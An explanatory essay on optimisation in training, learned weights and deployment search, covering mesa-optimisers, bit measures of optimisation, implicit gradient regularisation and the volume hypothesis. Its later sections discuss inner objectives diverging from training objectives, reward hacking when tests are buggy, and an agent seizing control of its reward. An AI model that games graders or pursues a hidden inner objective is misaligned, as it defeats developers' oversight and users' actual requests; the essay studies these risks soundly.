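# Optimisation in training, in learned weights and in search at deployment

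## What optimisation pressure is and where it acts

Optimisation, broadly, is the selection of options that score well on some criterion. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours high-scoring options. In an AI system built on a neural network, optimisation can happen at three levels. Training selects the network's weights, which are its internal numbers. The trained network may compare options against a criterion while it runs. Software around the network may generate many outputs and keep only the best. These levels can act together, since a search over outputs starts from a network that training has already shaped.

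A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) introduces the idea with the task of telling cats from dogs. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels becomes 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the network must turn these into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. It does this through layers of simple arithmetic, and adjustable numbers called weights determine what each layer does with its inputs. Running an input through all the layers once to get an output is called a forward pass. A language model works the same way on a far larger scale. One forward pass turns a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the model writes by repeating this for each token.

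Developers choose a loss, a formula that gives lower numbers to better outputs, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss over a large set of examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, does this in many small steps. In reinforcement learning, training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss. Developers then test the network on examples they kept out of training because, as Hanada explains, a network could memorise its training data and still fail on anything new. The last step is deployment, when people use the network, usually with its weights fixed.

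That last step can involve more than a single forward pass. In *Inference methods for deep learning*, a lecture at MIT, Isola (2024) distinguishes training from inference, when someone gives the trained model a query and wants the best answer. Isola lists several kinds of search under inference. The simplest is best-of-N, which draws N answers from the model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score.

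### What counts as an optimiser

Training optimises something, but whether the trained network also optimises anything depends on the definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent meets this definition, with possible weights as its search space and the loss as its objective. A route-planning program also meets it.

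A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm and does not search. Its designer searched through the possible ways of closing a bottle. Hubinger and colleagues group image classifiers, in general, with the bottle cap, because training optimised them for low error and they carry out the resulting computation without searching.

The bottle cap example comes from Filan (2018), *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan uses it to challenge a natural-looking definition based on effects, under which a system optimises an objective to the extent that the objective comes out much higher than it would if the system were absent or doing something random. The cap meets this definition, and so does Filan's liver, with Filan's bank balance as the objective, since a person without a working liver earns nothing. Calling a liver a wealth maximiser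 seems wrong, so Filan asked for a definition that refers to a system's inner workings, ideally one checkable from the source code without running the program. In a later review of the post, Filan was not aware that anyone had developed one.

The 2019 wording comes close, but it relies on the word "search", which is itself loosely defined. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, note that everyone accepts Monte Carlo tree search (a way of exploring the possible continuations of a game) as an example, while people disagree about natural selection and even gradient descent. They also point out that people often search without listing and scoring candidates. A chess player may look for threats and never enumerate moves, so a network could be searching over objects that don't resemble possible answers. The rival approach, which they take from Alex Flint, defines an optimising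 system by its behaviour, as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances. This definition is too broad when applied to computation inside a network. It would include an image classifier, because a classifier narrows an enormous range of pictures down to one label, which is not the kind of process anyone had in mind.

Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for the case where both training and the trained network optimise. The training process is the base optimiser, and the loss or reward by which it selects weights is the base objective. A trained network is a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser, if the algorithm that training found is itself a search. The term refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it. The criterion the network searches by is its mesa-objective, or inner objective. Programmers write the base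 objective, but the inner objective is whatever training found that produced good scores. Once training ends, the network's outputs depend only on what its weights compute, and no longer on the base objective. How readily training produces such networks is an open question.

### The three levels side by side

For example, developers train a coding assistant to write programs that work. While it runs, the assistant might compare several designs internally before it writes the first line. Its harness, the software that manages the model's tools and outputs, may also generate 16 complete programs, run each against a set of tests, and return the one that passes the most.

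| | Training | Learned optimiser (if there is one) | Deployment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process selects | Weights | Plans, moves or other internal options | Outputs, such as answers, programs or proofs |
| Criterion | Base objective: a loss or reward | Inner objective | Scorer: a test suite, proof checker, reward model or value network |
| When | Before release, and again in any further training | While the network runs | At each use, outside the network |
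| Who pays | The developer, once for each trained version | Whoever runs the network, as part of its ordinary running cost | Whoever runs the search, again for each query, and more for a larger search budget |
| Can a person read the criterion? | The formula, yes; a learned reward only in part | Not directly; researchers have to infer it from the weights or behaviour | Yes for tests and proof checkers; only in part for learned scorers |

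Yudkowsky (2008) made a similar point to the row on cost in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He observed that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, put in their effort once, whereas the program had to optimise every game afresh.

The last row matters most for anyone trying to check a system, but its "yes" needs qualification. NicholasKees and janus explain that in a search people built by hand, the target has a known form and a known place in the algorithm, and it's easy to see how a different target would change the result. Nobody yet knows what form the target would take in learned search. Many scorers fall between these cases. For example, a reward model is a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Its developers know where it sits in the search, but not what it will reward in an unusual case.

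### Measuring optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a measure that needs only a ranking of the options and a way to count them. Take the option that the process chose, find the share of all options that are at least as good, and convert the share to bits:

$$\text{bits} = -\log_2(\text{share of options at least as good as the one chosen})$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, uses the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, which is a share of one quarter, or 2 bits. For the best of 16 outcomes, the share is one in 16, or 4 bits. Each additional bit corresponds to halving the share.

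If the 16 options are random draws from a larger supply, such as a language model's possible answers, the figure is exactly 4 bits only when measured against the 16 themselves. Measured against the whole supply, it varies with luck. On average, one answer in 17 will be at least as good as the best of 16 draws (assuming no ties), which comes to 4.09 bits. Averaging the bits instead of the shares gives about 4.9, because a lucky run can find an extremely rare answer. "About 4 bits" is a fair summary. The number of draws that blind sampling needs grows quickly, though, and 20 bits takes around a million. Processes that achieve more than this have to use structure in the problem. NicholasKees and janus give the example of chess masters, who group pieces into familiar patterns and so never consider most of the possible arrangements.

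The number depends heavily on the baseline, the distribution of options that would have come up without the optimisation. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in one attempt out of 16. Against that baseline, a correct program represents 4 bits of optimisation. If further training raises the success rate to one in two, the same program represents only 1 bit against the new baseline, and training accounts for the other 3. Measuring only the search at deployment leaves out those 3 bits, because it uses the trained model as the baseline.

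Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagreed about whether any baseline is the right one. One pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the correct default distribution is more or less the whole problem. Another objected that the measure seems to make a system less of an optimiser the better one understands it, since a well-understood result is no surprise. The reply was that the measure depends on how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present, so knowledge of the optimiser doesn't affect it. This answers the second objection reasonably well but not the first, because someone still has to specify what would have happened without the optimiser.

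In the programming example, the 3 bits and the 1 bit add up to 4 because both steps use the same criterion and the second step's baseline is the result of the first. Bits measured on different criteria do not add up. For example, picking the essay that a reward model scores highest out of 16 applies 4 bits of optimisation on the reward model's criterion. If careful human readers rank the essays in the same order, the choice also counts as 4 bits on their criterion, but the total is still 4, not 8. If they rank them in exactly the opposite order, the chosen essay is the worst of the 16, and the choice counts as 0 bits on their criterion because all 16 are at least as good as it. So adding the bits from training, learned search and deployment search is not meaningful until we know how the three criteria relate.

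The measure also ignores margins, so a second place nearly as good as first counts the same as one that barely beats third. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries two repairs that use utilities (numerical values for how good each outcome is) instead of a ranking. Adding a single terrible outcome with zero probability to the list breaks one of them. In the other, doubling every utility doubles the bits, although the scale is arbitrary. Bits also measure only the result, not the effort behind it, so a search that scores a thousand candidates and finds them all tied achieves 0 bits. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post uses "power" for the result and "pressure" for the effort, but other writers use "pressure" for both.

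### Selection and control

The 2019 definition deliberately covers only search. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) responds that this leaves out half of what people mean by optimisation. Demski's example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. It constructs a candidate, gets a score for it, tries another, and after many rounds returns one. It can try any candidate without ruling out the others, and only the final output matters. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors, corrects its course, and flies only one path. Each correction changes which corrections remain possible, and no one can score the paths it didn't fly.

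This affects how far to trust a figure in bits. For simulated annealing, the candidates and the scoring rule are explicit, and anyone can compare the output with a random candidate. For the missile, an analyst has to imagine flights that never happened and choose a baseline among them, and two analysts may reasonably choose different baselines.

A controller can use selection internally. A chess program is a controller, since it has one game to play and every move counts, but it picks each move by selecting among many. Demski regards this as the best known way to build very powerful controllers. However, things begin to look like agents before they have any internal selection. A plant achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings, though no part of it appears to represent a target. A trained network might likewise steer firmly towards some outcome with no internal search, and an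 inspector who looked only for search would miss it. Demski tries several criteria for drawing a sharp boundary, finds a counterexample to each, and ends the post still "somewhat confused".

Gradient descent and deployment search are both forms of selection, and a learned optimiser performs selection by definition. A network that acts in the world is a controller whether or not it searches internally. A single task can involve both selection and control. An assistant that drafts 16 versions of an email and sends the best is selecting until it sends, and after that it is a controller because it has only one path.

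### Direct and amortised optimisation

A further distinction concerns when a system does the work of solving a problem. Direct optimisation solves each case when it arises. Given a case $c$, it looks for

$$x^*(c) = \arg\max_x \ \text{score}(x, c)$$

and starts again for the next case. Monte Carlo tree search is an example: from the position on the board the program builds a tree of possible continuations, estimates how promising they are, plays a move, and searches again on its next turn.

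Amortised optimisation does the work in advance. It starts from a dataset $D$ of cases with good solutions and looks for weights $\theta$ that make a function $f_\theta$ reproduce those solutions with as small a loss $L$ as possible, on average:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(c,x)\sim D}\,[\,L(f_\theta(c), x)\,]$$

A network that has learned from millions of chess positions and chooses a move in a new position with a single forward pass is an example of amortised optimisation. The term comes from accounting, where amortising a large cost means spreading it over many later uses. Isola gives "amortized inference" as another name for learning.

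The second formula contains its own minimisation, which gradient descent carries out. Training therefore solves one very large problem directly, so that the network doesn't have to solve problems directly later. A forward pass is amortised by default. A learned optimiser would be the exception, because it would run a direct search inside a function that training produced as a shortcut. The length of that search would be limited. NicholasKees and janus point out that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, has a hard cap on the number of successive steps in one prediction.

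Deployment search is direct, but it is rarely used without trained components. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, searches a tree for each move, using trained networks to propose moves and estimate who is winning. Its strength therefore comes partly from training and partly from the search budget, and two equally strong programs may depend on these in very different proportions.

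## How stochastic gradient descent selects weights

Each small step of stochastic gradient descent follows the same procedure. The training program draws a small batch of examples at random, runs the network on them and averages the loss. It then computes the gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Finally it moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

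$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - h\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, and $h$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The method is "stochastic" because it uses a random batch to estimate the gradient over the whole dataset. The estimate is noisy but takes less computation than calculating the gradient exactly.

A model with one weight, $w$, predicts $y$ as $w \times x$. The batch contains two examples, in which $y$ is 3 when $x$ is 1, and 6 when $x$ is 2. The weight starts at 1, so the predictions are 1 and 2, the errors are 2 and 4, and the loss, which is the average squared error, is (4 + 16) / 2 = 10. The gradient is −10, so the loss falls as $w$ rises. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−10) = 2, and the loss drops to 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight would jump to 6, past the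 correct value of 3, and the loss would rise to 22.5.

Training a large network applies the same arithmetic to billions of weights at once. The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so the program never compares two finished networks. Vegesna and Dahal (2025) point out in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* that gradient descent typically settles in one minimum of the loss and has no mechanism for exploring others that might work better on new data.

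### What the loss or reward measures

Language models get most of their training from next-token prediction. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is 2 bits when the model gives the right token a probability of one quarter, and 1 bit when the probability is one half. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the data, which Hanada explains with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20. This result is most probable if the chance of heads is 0.85. Likewise, if a phrase continues with a particular word in 17 of its 20 appearances in the training text, the loss on those 20 is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of 0.85. The probability that minimises the loss therefore depends on how often people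 wrote something, whether or not it is true.

Supervised fine-tuning usually keeps this formula and changes the data. Developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to predict them token by token, generally computing the loss only on the response. The loss measures how well the model predicts the example's exact wording, so an equally good answer in different words can still have a high loss.

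In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a scorer rates them. The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average over the answers $y$ that the model would give to a prompt $x$. The scorer may be a test suite that offers no gradient at all, but the policy gradient gets around this. ("Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for a system that chooses actions, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$.)

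$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely, and the reward $R(y)$ sets how far the weights move in that direction. The program samples an answer, scores it and makes it more probable in proportion to its score. For an answer of many tokens, the logarithm is a sum over the tokens, and in this basic form every token's term is multiplied by the same reward, even if that token contributed nothing to the success.

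Suppose a model chooses between answer A, which earns a reward of 1, and answer B, which earns 0. It picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where the weight $\theta$ starts at 0, so both answers are equally likely at first. If the model samples A, one step with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.5 to $\theta$, which raises the probability of A to about 62%. If it samples B, $\theta$ doesn't change. Most implementations subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. With a baseline of 0.5, sampling either answer raises the probability of A to about 56%. The average update is the same as before, but less noisy. However, if the baseline is the average over several attempts at one problem and they all fail, every reward equals the baseline and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

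A pass-or-fail reward carries very little information. If the model passes with probability $p$, the average information in one result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is never more than 1 bit. It reaches 1 when the model passes half the time and falls to about 0.08 when it passes once in a hundred attempts. (A rare pass is worth 6.6 bits by itself, but 99 nearly worthless failures bring down the average.) This limit applies to each episode, that is, each complete attempt, however long it was. Fine-tuning on a 1,000-token response that surprises the model by 1 bit per token supplies 1,000 bits. The attempt may also contain new information, such as error messages from a tool, but the basic policy gradient doesn't train the model to predict those. Low information doesn't imply a small effect on behaviour, since a few bits can be enough to decide which of several existing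 skills the model uses. How this plays out when developers train models to reason is a matter for the section on language models.

### What the loss leaves open

Gradient descent acts on any feature of the network that affects the loss on the training data, whether or not the developers know the feature exists. If a habit of checking for negative numbers lowers the loss on programming problems, gradient descent strengthens the weights that produce it. It does the same for a habit of guessing what the test writer forgot, if that also lowers the loss. The training data creates no pressure for or against a change that leaves the loss on every training example the same. Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which does act on such changes, but it isn't designed to produce any particular behaviour either.

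Selecting weights by their training loss leaves open how the network behaves on inputs unlike the training data and which algorithm it uses. If every cat in a set of photographs is indoors and every dog is outdoors, a network that detects furniture can have as low a loss as one that detects cats, and the difference appears only on photographs such as one of a cat in a garden. A network might also add two-digit numbers from a memorised table or by carrying digits, and its loss on two-digit sums would be zero either way. Those two methods would give different answers on three-digit sums, but a loss computed from outputs can't distinguish algorithms that give the same output on every possible input. Two sorting methods can be equivalent in this way, as can a network that reaches its answers by internal search and one that gives the same answers without it.

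Inductive biases are the tendencies that determine which particular set of weights training ends with. The best known is simplicity bias, which means that among the functions that fit the training data, training tends to produce simple ones. "Simple" has several technical meanings, such as having a short description, or having few inputs for which a tiny change would flip the output.

### The implicit gradient penalty

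One bias comes from the update rule itself. Following the slope of the loss continuously would trace a smooth path, but gradient descent moves in jumps and lands slightly off it. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the effect. For small enough learning rates, the jumps stay closer to a smooth path down a different loss:

$$\widetilde{L}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{h}{4}\,\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2$$

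The extra term is a penalty on steep places, and it grows with the learning rate. Nobody put it there.

In the one-weight model, the real step went from 1 to exactly 2. A smooth path down the original loss, run for the same "time" of 0.1, would reach only 1.79, while one down the modified loss would come much closer, reaching 1.93. The penalty appears only when the step is compared with the smooth path. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that comparing a full-batch step with $-h\nabla L$ shows no penalty, because the step is defined as $-h\nabla L$.

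With one weight there is only one solution, so the penalty changes only the path the weight takes to reach it. Barrett and Dherin therefore use a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, which predicts $a \times b \times x$. If the correct product is 3, weights of 3 and 1 fit the data perfectly, and so do two weights of about 1.73. The loss surface is steeper around the first pair, and in their simulations larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller weights, in the flatter region. The penalty is zero at any exact minimum, so it can't make one perfect solution score better than another. It acts while the weights are moving towards a minimum, and it doesn't help them escape from a poor local one.

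Barrett and Dherin also trained five-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, using seven learning rates and six widths. Larger learning rates and larger networks went with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy, as the formula predicts. Because the learning rate also affects other things, they ran a control in which they explicitly added a gradient penalty to the loss. For a larger network trained on photographs, this raised test accuracy by more than 12%, which is decent evidence that such a penalty can help. It is weaker evidence that the implicit penalty explains why ordinary training works, and they expect the implicit penalty to be only part of the explanation for large networks.

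Their derivation covers gradient descent on the full dataset. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extended the analysis to random batches, and *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) gives the form for a single batch, where the same penalty uses that batch's gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, and the formula does not apply unchanged to that method. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) analyses that case separately.

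### Is the bias in the optimiser or the architecture?

The alternative explanation needs no special property of gradient descent. Wu, Zhu and E (2017) argued in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* that solutions which work on new data occupy far more of the space of possible weights than solutions which don't, so training from a random start will nearly always reach a good one. On this view, the bias comes from the architecture, which determines how weights map to functions.

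Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions found by stochastic gradient descent with those found by sampling weights at random. They trained a network up to a million times from different random starts to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images and stopping each run once the network made no training errors. They then recorded how it labelled 100 test images, treating each of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible labellings as a separate function. They also estimated how often each function would appear if they instead drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training data. The two sets of frequencies were very close, and the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling. The frequencies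 also agreed closely for Adam and other variants of gradient descent. The most common functions were simple and had low error.

The weak point is the random sampling. Doing it directly would take impossibly long, so Mingard and colleagues estimated its results with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that matches a neural network exactly only when its layers are infinitely wide. They also accept that the choice of optimiser and its settings makes smaller differences.

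Chiang, Ni and colleagues sampled real networks in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their "guess and check" procedure draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeats until the network classifies the whole training set correctly. This is feasible only for tiny problems, so they used two classes and between 2 and 32 training images, with a network of more than 10,000 weights. Guess and check had test accuracy comparable to gradient descent's. They named their explanation for this the volume hypothesis.

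For that comparison, Chiang and colleagues sorted networks into groups with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights, and compared accuracy within each group. In slides for the same work, they say that without this sorting gradient descent would do "much much better". Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the near-tie also depended on starting weights that held gradient descent back. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are large enough to make a network very confident as soon as it gets the training images right, which leaves almost no gradient, so training effectively stops early. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent scored 83.6% from that start, against 82.8% for guess and check. From a standard start it scored 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this kind of network doesn't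 change its classifications.

Peleg and Hein also found that increasing width improved the results of gradient descent but barely changed those of random sampling, while increasing depth made both worse. They attribute the effect of width to the optimiser and the effect of depth to the architecture. But *Neural Redshift* (2024) gives evidence for the architecture's role that their criticism does not undermine. Its experiments reproduced the success of random sampling with a different loss function, but not with an architecture built to lack the usual preference for simple functions. So random sampling does well because ordinary architectures make simple functions common, and the shape of the loss matters little.

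Later work has moved the question from which side is right to how much each contributes. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) still describes it as "increasingly evident" that gradient descent behaves like uniform sampling among the networks that fit. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, give reasons for more caution. They noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very little data, whereas a study that supported the volume hypothesis had used much more. To cover the middle ground, they took networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1 and used a technique from statistical physics to estimate how many perfectly fitting networks have each level of test accuracy. The table gives the lead of stochastic gradient descent over a typical random solution, in percentage points of test accuracy. (Fashion-MNIST is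 a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST.)

| Dataset and network | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as data grows. It clearly shrinks from 30 to 300 images. From 300 to 600, it shrinks in three of the six rows and grows slightly in the other three, by less than the variation between training runs. With full-batch gradient descent, it shrinks in five of the six. We don't know whether it would keep shrinking towards zero with more data, and the largest runs already took more than three weeks.

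Theory gives support to both sides. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves for matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for neural networks, that guess and check gets worse as width increases and better as depth increases. The depth result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein measured, and in the experiments by Pakman and colleagues wider networks usually improved the random solutions, so the effects of width and depth seem to depend on the setting. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that a network drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data will probably do well on new data if a much smaller network could also explain it. The small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of slightly different ways, and these outnumber the bad solutions. For a large network of width $W$ and depth $D$, a small one of width $w$ and depth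 $d$, and $n$ training examples, the error rate is at most of the order of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. With $W$ = 1,000, $D$ = 10, $w$ = 10 and $d$ = 3, the top line is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. A version of the result holds even when some training labels are wrong. It shows that a clever optimiser isn't necessary for good generalisation, but not that real optimisers sample uniformly.

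The evidence therefore favours an explanation in which the architecture makes simple functions common and gradient descent adds an advantage that is large when data is scarce. None of these experiments used a language model. They also compared networks by their answers to test questions of the same kind as the training questions, so two networks with different internal algorithms counted as the same function if their answers matched. Simplicity bias may well influence which algorithm a network learns, but these experiments did not measure that. The next section discusses what such an influence could mean for learned optimisers.

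### Does reward become the goal?

In reinforcement learning, policy gradient methods use reward as a number that multiplies an update to the weights. This strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. The network need not receive the number as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward. People often say that such a system "wants" reward or "tries to maximise" it, which Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) confuses the training process with its product.

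If a coding assistant earns a reward whenever its program passes the tests, the computations behind a success might amount to "handle the edge cases", "write what the user asked for" or "find out what the tests check", and each would earn the same reward. For the assistant to care about reward itself, thoughts about reward would have to influence its actions in successful episodes, so that training could strengthen them. Turner thinks this is far from guaranteed. He adds that an agent that already cares about something else and understands how training works would have a reason not to seize control of its reward, because the resulting updates would change what it cares about.

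Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that gradient descent selects policies that get a lot of reward. If a system understands its situation well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will earn at least as much reward as trying to complete the task, and more wherever the two differ, for instance when a test has a bug. He would expect enough training to favour the first kind of policy. The disagreement is then about whether small local updates can produce such a policy from a network that pays no attention to reward. Turner's case looks strongest for a network that starts from random weights. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about graders, tests and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so the relevant concepts are available from the start.

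Another objection is that some systems do use reward as an explicit criterion. A planner that predicts the reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction is optimising predicted reward because its programmers designed it to. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the environment. He accepts that a trained network could come to value reward but denies that it must. Christiano agreed that learned policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything.

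In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, both accept that the base objective doesn't fix the inner objective by definition, but they disagree about which inner objectives are likely. High reward in training can't settle this, because an assistant that aims to fulfil the user's request and one that aims to pass the tests will score the same as long as the tests are sound. Researchers can tell them apart only in cases where the tests are wrong, which is also where reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) becomes possible.

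## Why training might produce a network that optimises

A network has an inner objective only if it searches, so before asking which inner objectives are likely, we need to ask whether training would produce a network that searches. People on both sides have relied on argument rather than measurement. Hubinger and colleagues chose to offer theory instead of examples because in 2019 they thought existing systems would show the effect only in an artificial setup. They call their work "still only speculative". Researchers have since found planning in some networks that play Sokoban and chess, but the arguments predate those results.

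### A toy model

Good performance takes a minimum number of bits of optimisation to rule out the policies that do worse. Training can do this by tuning the weights, or the network can do it while it runs. In noughts and crosses, training can do all of it because a few simple rules give perfect play, but chess has far too many positions for training to prepare a reply to each one.

Hubinger and colleagues turned this into a small model. Training has $P$ bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The environment has $N$ kinds of instance, and each needs a completely different policy. A network that applies $x$ bits of optimisation at run time costs $f(x)$ bits to find. The remaining training bits go into tuning, which has to cover all $N$ kinds, so each kind gets only its share. The $x$ bits need no sharing out, because the network applies all of them to whichever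 instance it faces. Training is then assumed to choose the $x$ that maximises the total for each instance:

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \qquad \text{with } f(x) \le P$$

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x)$ is $10x^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = N/20$. Another bit at run time is worth having as long as it takes fewer than $N$ training bits, because $N$ bits of tuning improve each instance by only one bit. At $x = 10$, all 1,000 training bits are used, so $x$ can't go higher.

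| Kinds of instance, N | Best x | Training bits spent on the search | Tuning bits per instance | Total bits per instance | Total without learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With 20 kinds of instance, the learned search adds half a bit to a total of 50 bits, so training would do almost as well without it. With 200 kinds, the search doubles the total, and the whole training budget goes into finding it.

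The result depends heavily on assuming that every kind of instance needs its own policy. If a thousand programming problems require only 20 distinct skills, then $N$ is 20 and the best $x$ is 1, not 10. Hubinger and colleagues admit that $N$ is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels.

The model also assumes that the difficulty of finding a search algorithm, $f(x)$, doesn't depend on $N$, because a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it is applied. But a search needs to know which options exist, what each would lead to and how good that would be, and learning all this could well be harder in a more varied environment. If $f(x)$ were $0.5Nx^2$, which is the same as before at $N = 20$, the best $x$ would be 1 for every $N$ from 20 to 2,000, so more variety would no longer favour more search.

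The model also leaves out any fixed number of bits needed to do any search at all. Suppose search needed 500 bits on top of the $10x^2$. Then the best $x$ would stay at 0 until $N$ reached about 141, where it would jump to about 7. In the model, training can make that jump, but gradient descent moves in small steps and might never make it.

A network can also do only a limited amount of computation. If it has room for 3 bits of search, the best $x$ stays at 3 from $N$ = 60 on, and the rest of the optimisation comes from tuning. Finally, adding the two kinds of bits assumes that the inner objective agrees with the base objective on the training instances, so the model can't be used to predict what happens when the two objectives differ.

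### What else would favour or hinder search

Gradient descent can arrive at an algorithm only if nearly every step on the way lowers the loss, which is a version of what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. A network gains nothing from generating options until it can evaluate them, so much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it helps. The parts might, however, be useful for something else first. To predict what people will do, a network may have to model how they plan, and it could then reuse the same machinery for its own planning. This would apply to any network that learns from human writing.

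A preference for short descriptions might lead training to produce a network that optimises. For example, a network might have to output a path through one long, complicated maze. A general method for finding paths has a shorter description than a list of every turn. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one. The effect should be greatest where the details vary a lot but one strategy handles all of them, as in chess and Go. A classifier that has to learn random labels would gain nothing, because random labels have no pattern to compress.

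Memory also makes search easier, because a network that can store intermediate results and return to them at the next step has more time to finish a long computation. A penalty on running time discourages search, since it favours heuristics worked out in advance during training. Developers can also build a search into the system by hand, as AlphaGo's developers did, which leaves less for a learned search to contribute. They can then choose or train the search criterion directly, although a learned criterion may still be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Developers can also keep each system's task narrow, so that $N$ stays small.

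These are all hypotheses about tendencies, and nobody has estimated how strong any of the tendencies is. A large language model has a varied task, human data, a lot of capacity and a fixed number of steps in each forward pass, so several of the tendencies may apply at once, and we can't tell from the hypotheses which would dominate.

### Does search waste computation?

The compression argument ignores running time, and a 2022 essay, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, criticises it for this. The usual formal measure of a short description is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the job, however slowly it runs. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is perhaps the shortest sorting program, but it is hopelessly slow in practice. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the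 computer's. Gradient descent, by contrast, has to get the best approximate answer it can from a network with limited computation and memory. The essay gives the example of a network with 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation used to compare candidates cannot be used for better heuristics. The essay therefore expects the result to be something like a diffuse bundle of heuristics, except in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes.

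This raises the question of what kind of simplicity gradient descent favours. One commenter argued for something close to the volume hypothesis, in which training tends to produce simple behaviours without measuring the length of any description. The reply gave the counterexample of a model that is a single matrix of weights. Almost every random matrix has no description shorter than itself, so the preference for short descriptions would be tiny. The experiments on simplicity bias don't resolve this because they compared only the networks' answers.

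Beren Millidge, who drew the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation, has a related objection about architecture. A tree search repeats an operation many times and branches as it goes, so Millidge thinks it would be quite hard to fit a powerful one into the limited steps of a forward pass. He is uncertain about this and expects that larger networks or new architectures could change it. (Reasoning in text is one way round the limit, since a model that writes out its steps runs many forward passes.)

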